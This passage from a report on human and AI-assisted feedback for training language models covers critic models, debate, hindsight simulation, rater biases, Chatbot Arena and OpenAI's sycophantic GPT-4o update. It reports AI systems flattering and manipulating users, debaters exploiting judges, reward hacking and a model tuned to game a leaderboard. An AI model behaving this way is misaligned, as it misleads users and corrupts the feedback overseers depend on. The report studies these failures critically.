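| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of criticisms that were invalid hardly changed, but labelers made more criticisms overall. The figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Labelers still missed 55% of the planted flaws, and the critiques didn't save them time.

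Labelers also became stricter with summaries written by the model. They criticized 54% of these summaries without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted flaws, so it is harder to tell how much of the change came from real errors.

Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people compare answers but found that task harder to work with, so their main results are about finding flaws, not choosing between outputs. They didn't train a reward model or a policy on the assisted judgments.

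They also found that their models could recognize some bad summaries without being able to explain what was wrong, so the models' critiques can't help evaluators with those flaws. The gap between recognizing flaws and explaining them didn't shrink as the models got larger.

#### Critiques of computer code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the edited code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

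Contractors reviewing code without help caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They made fewer comments, and some didn't know the programming libraries involved. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. An earlier reviewer had already found these errors, so they were probably easier to find than average.

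CriticGPT also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. Contractors who started from its critiques and edited them wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They raised false alarms more often than people working alone but less often than CriticGPT. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own.

False alarms matter because they can reverse a comparison. Suppose a reviewer has to choose between a program with a serious bug and a sound one. The reviewer rejects whichever program the critic flags, and guesses if it flags both or neither. If the critic flags a share h of buggy programs and a share f of sound ones, then:

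reviewer's accuracy = 1/2 + (h − f) / 2

With h = 80% and f = 30%, the reviewer is right 75% of the time. A critic that reports more problems might raise h to 90% and f to 50%, which lowers accuracy to 70%. But if the reviewer can dismiss half of the original critic's false alarms without dismissing any real bugs, accuracy rises to 82.5%.

McAleese and colleagues could make the critiques longer or shorter, but didn't know which length would produce the best training data. Finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each length, which they considered too expensive. They assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They also warn that a critic may introduce its own consistent biases.

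They also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem and contractors looked again, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the result suggests that a critic can help engineers decide which old labels to recheck.

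### Relying too much on the assistant

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. The raters would then add little to the assistant's own judgment.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated sentences with different kinds of AI assistance. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance. Also showing the assistant's confidence didn't prevent it.

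The same kind of display reduced the opposite mistake, under-reliance, in which people ignore an assistant that is right. In that part of the analysis, raters who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning were 86% accurate, or 84% if they also saw the assistant's confidence. Leaving out the verdict might make people check more carefully, but they might also reject more good advice.

An assistant's help makes raters more accurate only if the assistant is right often enough. Suppose raters are 70% accurate without help. With help, they are 85% accurate when the assistant is right and 45% accurate when it is wrong. They do better with help only if the assistant is right more than 62.5% of the time. Training a policy on these ratings could make the assistant right less often, because the policy may learn to produce errors that the assistant misses.

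Another way to use an assistant is to divide the cases between people and the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "hybridization" for combining their separate labels. In the experiment on sentences, the human accuracy figures cover only cases where the model was at most 62% confident in its rating. Sending only such cases to people saves their time, but they would never see the model's confident mistakes.

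### Hearing both sides

With a single critic, the evaluator has to spot false alarms alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

A student who can't read Chinese has to judge a lecture that relies on a mistranslated Chinese document. One AI system defends the lecture, and the other points to the sentence that the lecturer got wrong. The first replies that the translation is correct, so the dispute narrows to one word, which the student can look up. The student doesn't have to translate the document, but must still be able to judge what that word means. If a false explanation of the word sounds better than the true one, the wrong side can win.

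Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where a person evaluates an answer without hearing the case against it.

#### When the judge can't see the text

Many experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In early tests, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the hidden text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

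In this setting, debaters can give the judge information from the text, and an opponent can object if they misrepresent it. The judge may well understand the decisive passage after hearing about it, so these results are weaker evidence about cases in which the judge has all the material but can't evaluate it.

#### When the judge lacks the skill

Debate results are weaker when no information is hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both studies used language models as judges.

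Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, split into five groups, on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people don't know well. One claim was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights, and the false alternative was that the policy had only supported early research. In each group, about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

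Three groups read a debate about the claim they were judging, and two of them then discussed it. A fourth group had a consultancy session instead. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the debate or consultancy, but not after any later discussion.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
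| Debate, followed by discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first group's gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But that group started well below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so part of its gain may reflect an unlucky start. In a simple average of the three debate groups, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 48% to 58%. Debate therefore probably helped, but people still answered wrongly about 40% of the time.

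The fifth group read a debate about one claim and then judged a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

Discussion after the debate changed accuracy little, from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups of people and from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who talked with language models. Combining separate votes looked more promising. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

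Confidence also helped to identify the more accurate judgments. When people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% across all judgments. Engineers could keep these confident judgments and send the rest to an expert, but only about 28% of judgments met that threshold.

The researchers wrote the claims themselves and didn't have specialists check them. The questions depended more on knowing unfamiliar facts than on following long chains of reasoning, so the results may not apply to difficult proofs or large programs.

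An earlier human study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. Participants with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. The results suggest that a single persuasive consultant can talk people out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a participant's first view, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among people with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

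#### From better judgments to better policies

The two human studies measured judges' accuracy and didn't train anything on their decisions. Hiring people to judge thousands of debates would be expensive, so engineers might use language models instead. Carro and colleagues tested models as judges without giving them any prior beliefs, and the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. These models could often answer correctly on their own, so a debate added less useful information and could still mislead them.

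Carro and colleagues summarize a few experiments that trained models through debate. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, which made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. In reward hacking, a policy earns a high score without doing what its designers want.

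These training results are closer to what engineers need than a test on fixed debates, but they don't show that human judges would produce the same improvement.

### Waiting for the consequences

Some judgments are hard because the person makes them too early. Suppose a student asks an AI shopping assistant for a cheap recorder that lasts through a full day of lectures. The assistant recommends one and falsely promises ten hours of battery life. The student is pleased and rates the answer 9 out of 10. An honest answer, that the cheap recorder lasts only four hours and a suitable one costs more, would get a 7.

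A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the false promise 2 points higher than the honest answer. After the recorder stops working at lunchtime, the student would lower the false promise's rating to 3 and keep the honest answer's at 7. Ratings collected at the end of the day would therefore put the honest answer 4 points ahead. The student can make this judgment with the skills they already have once they know what happened.

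Feedback collected after the event is called hindsight feedback. Collecting it can take days or years, and by then the bad advice has already done harm. *RLHS* (2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give feedback. In the example, the student would read that the battery ran out at lunchtime and then rate the assistant's answer, without buying the recorder.

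Researchers tested hindsight simulation with human participants and in simulations of three kinds of AI consultant. Compared with RLHF based on immediate feedback, it significantly increased the real benefit to users while keeping their satisfaction high. Unlike tests of evaluator accuracy, these experiments measured how well the trained policies served users.

The simulated outcome is itself a proxy, and it may be wrong. Suppose the simulation correctly shows the battery failing with probability s, and otherwise shows the recorder lasting all day. The false promise then gets an average rating of:

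3s + 9(1 − s) = 9 − 6s

This is below the 7 that the honest answer gets whenever s is above one third. Even a mediocre simulation would therefore train the policy toward honest answers if its mistakes were random. But if it usually revealed false promises about batteries and never revealed false promises about warranties, the policy could learn to invent warranties.

*RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over several stages. The effect of career advice, for instance, depends on later choices by the person, employers and many others. A language model can write a believable story about those choices even if they are unlikely.

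For some tasks, engineers can use real outcomes instead. Yang and colleagues point out that when success visibly changes an agent's environment, the change can serve as feedback. For example, software can run a program or check whether a booking went through. For the shopping assistant, engineers could follow up on a sample of real purchases, before and after training, and compare them with the simulated ones.

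## What deployed systems and their raters show

Companies already collect a lot of feedback from real use. Most of it is clicks, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and votes that people give before they know how a purchase or a piece of advice turned out.

### Clicks on search results

Someone searching the web sees a result's title, a line or two of text and its place in the list, but not the page itself. A click is therefore a guess about the page, based on how the listing looks. It also depends on whether the person looked that far down the list. Search engineers often write this as:

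chance of a click = chance of looking at that position × chance of clicking after looking

Suppose in 1,000 searches for "jaguar", 300 people click a carmaker's page at the top and 160 click an animal page in third place. Position bias is the part of this 140-click difference that comes from the order of the results. If the engine treats clicks as judgments of relevance, it will keep the carmaker's page on top, where it will collect still more clicks.

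Engineers can measure it by showing the same result in different positions to randomly chosen users. If 30% of them click it at the top and 12% in third place, the formula implies that people look at third place 40% as often as first place. Engineers can then count each third-place click as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 clicks. The animal page's 160 clicks become 400, which puts it ahead.

This correction can magnify noise. If people look at a low position only 1% as often as the top one, one careless click there counts as 100 clicks. The formula also leaves out that people may click the top result more readily because they trust the engine's ranking. A page with a misleading title attracts undeserved clicks in every position. Engineers can discount clicks when people leave the page immediately, but a fluent lecture full of errors may hold a student's attention as long as an accurate one.

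### Bing's paid judges

Search companies also pay people to open results and grade them. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) examined labels in use at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most of the judges in the study worked under good conditions. Those who graded web pages earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush. They had also read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors kept checking their work.

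In April 2021, one of Bing's quality scores fell almost 1.5 points on a 100-point scale nearly overnight. It usually varied by about 0.1 points from day to day. The team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop, and the judging system and workload had not changed. The unusual labels came mostly from judges in a few countries, and when the team collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

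The score fell just as a major religious festival began, and the festival was observed mostly in the countries with the biggest changes. Fasting or disrupted routines may have affected the judges, but nobody interviewed them, so the cause remains a guess. The score drew on tens of thousands of labels a day, enough for independent errors to nearly cancel out, so many judges must have shifted in the same direction at once.

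Thomas and colleagues then looked for other influences on Bing's labels:

| Influence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Time of day | from 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | from 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
| Each hour of a judging session | +1.1 points |
| Each earlier page seen from the same website | +0.5 points |
| Appearing on the left in a side-by-side comparison | preferred about 2% more often by experienced judges |
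| Each additional type of task in a day | −0.3% agreement with known answers |

Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 in the morning. Two versions of Bing usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges graded the old version before dawn and the new one at lunchtime, the timing could make the new version look better or hide a real decline.

Judges also got faster during a session, and their scores became higher and less varied. Thomas and colleagues think tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it. When a judge's first label in a session was "bad", later labels in that session were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect".

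The preference for the left was much stronger among novices. In one test, 1,000 novices compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a white background and the other a neon green one that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Averaging the two gives 26.5% and removes the advantage of being on the left, just as moving search results around reveals position bias.

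Individual judges differed far more than this. Their typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, with the middle half of judges spanning 13 points. But if engineers assign pages at random, strict and lenient judges grade both versions of the engine, and their differences largely cancel out. A two-point effect on only one version distorts the comparison more. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend having judges grade all versions at the same time, and grading some pages twice to reveal any shift between batches.

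### How raters do the work

Conditions are often worse for crowd workers who earn a fixed amount per task. In *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, Han, Maddalena and colleagues (2020) interviewed and surveyed workers and recorded their clicks and keystrokes during relevance judging. They found that workers often used shortcuts to finish sooner, which raised their hourly earnings. Some shortcuts may be harmless, such as using a keyboard command instead of a mouse click, but a worker who looks only for the query's words on a page may miss what the page says about them.

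On Bing's platform, more than half of the judges worked on several types of task within a 12-minute period. According to Thomas and colleagues, most judges have an incentive to do as much work as possible without the system flagging them as careless. Judges who switched more frequently between task types agreed less with known answers, but switching may not have caused their mistakes. Some may have switched because they were struggling with a task and wanted to avoid being blocked.

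Raters can describe working conditions that never appear in a log. If a chatbot rater reported having ten minutes for each answer and having to judge drug doses without medical training, that would be good evidence that the job is rushed and that some of the judgments are too hard for the rater.

The report alone wouldn't show that the chatbot gives worse medical advice as a result. Engineers may have discarded the doubtful ratings, combined them with better ones, or trained mostly on something else. To find out, they would have to train separate models on ratings made under different conditions. The studies of Bing's judges and of crowd workers measured how people labeled but didn't train models to compare the effects.

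### Public votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, whose votes trained one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study, also publishes a leaderboard. The rankings come from fitting a form of the Bradley-Terry model to visitors' choices between anonymous models. Visitors decide how carefully to check the answers.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much the look of an answer affects these votes. LMSYS, the group then running the site, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model:

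log odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + style effects × (A's style − B's style)

The features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others. Between equally strong models, one unit more on LMSYS's normalized length scale would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

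Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the adjustment could remove some real quality along with the padding, because a model that writes out its reasoning on a math problem produces a longer answer and may be more likely to get it right. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that separating the two would require randomized trials. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

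*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, also examined tone and emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The number of emojis made almost no difference after adjustment for length, formatting and tone.

Researchers can better separate style from accuracy when they know which answers contain errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Language models became better evaluators, especially on facts, when they rated accuracy separately from other qualities, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. This suggests that the crowd workers had trouble finding the errors, rather than simply giving accuracy too little weight.

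#### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the Arena. Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments of AI outputs, reports that Meta had tuned this version specifically for the leaderboard and that it answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone, the model's rank fell.

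Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Its staff may have checked the answers more carefully than the voters did, but some of the disagreement may reflect taste, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 models on the Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and that Google tested 10 between January and March. A company that tests many versions can publish the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection with the public as the judge, so some of the winner's lead will be luck.

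Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In their simulations, testing several versions raised the best score much further, though they report the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

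LMArena, which now runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions differ in quality, and that Singh and colleagues chose this figure arbitrarily. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, 11 points would raise the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to under 52%, while 100 points would raise it to 64%. LMArena adds that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

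The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues concluded that only a few companies knew they could test many private versions. LMArena replied that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and lets any developer submit models, as capacity allows. Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it. LMArena agreed that when a developer has tested more than 10 versions at once, it will label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

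A model that is better at pleasing voters keeps that advantage even after new votes remove luck from its score. LMArena argues that any large gain must come from a substantial improvement to the model. This is true only if voters reliably prefer better answers, and the results on length and factual errors cast doubt on that. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects that an early reply from LMArena ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but the best.

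To test whether developers could train for the Arena as well as select for it, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of prompts designed to resemble the Arena's, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that a language model, not a person, judges ArenaHard. The result therefore shows that models can specialize in Arena-style prompts, but not how many human votes they would gain.

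Developers may build voters' tastes into their models without intending to. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data can give a reward model a significant bias toward certain formats.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

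OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how changes that look safe separately could do this. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a new signal puts the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the new signal has a weight of 15%, the honest answer still wins:

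0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40

Adding a second signal with the same preference and weight reverses the order:

0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20

OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so this illustrates the explanation without confirming it.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations of behavior, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released it. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

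By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Afterwards, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

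This account is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, since returning to the previous version restored more balanced behavior. The evidence that thumbs ratings were responsible is weaker. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would have to train the model with and without them, changing nothing else, and it has not published such a comparison.

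### Ratings today and regret later

Two studies from 2026 compare what people like at the time with what happens afterwards. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. One chatbot agreed with and supported the user's views, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged them.

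People rated their conversations with the agreeable chatbot as more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to follow its advice. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the agreeable group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

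Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three chatbot styles. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. Training a model on these choices would mostly reward it for making people feel understood.

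In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used software to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these effects.

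The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. Many continued to believe it, so they had no reason to complain. Ratings were well below average when users had gone against their own values by acting on the model's advice or judgments. For example, some had sent messages that Claude wrote and quickly regretted it. But regret was often one of the signs the software used to identify these cases, so the low ratings partly result from how Sharma and colleagues found the cases.

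The ratings also covered whole conversations, so someone may have given a thumbs-up for sympathy or clear writing despite the risky advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky answer. The study could detect regret only if users mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would have missed someone who realized the mistake a month later and never returned.

Sharma and colleagues also tested reward models directly. They wrote prompts that invited risky answers and used best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt. Even a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes picked the riskier answer, and using it didn't reliably reduce the risk. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

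### Scale and comparison groups

Real use can reveal problems too rare to show up in most experiments. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, their sample would contain about 1,500 cases, while an experiment with 500 conversations would probably contain none. The people in the Claude sample also had real problems and might act on the answers.

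Without a comparison group, a company can misread a change in ratings. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared a standard chatbot with two personalized versions over several sessions. Participants in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent over time. A company that had personalized it for everyone might have credited personalization for the rise. Neither personalized version made a significant difference to how much people regretted their decisions or the information they had shared.

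A company can create a comparison group by withholding an update from randomly chosen users. OpenAI meant its user trials to allow such a comparison, but they didn't detect the sycophancy because they measured whether people liked the model rather than whether it served the intended goal.

The company could contact a random sample of users from both groups a month later and ask what they did with the advice and how it turned out. The sample would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, since they may have the most regrets. Specialists could also check a sample of the original answers, because some users will still believe a false answer a month later.
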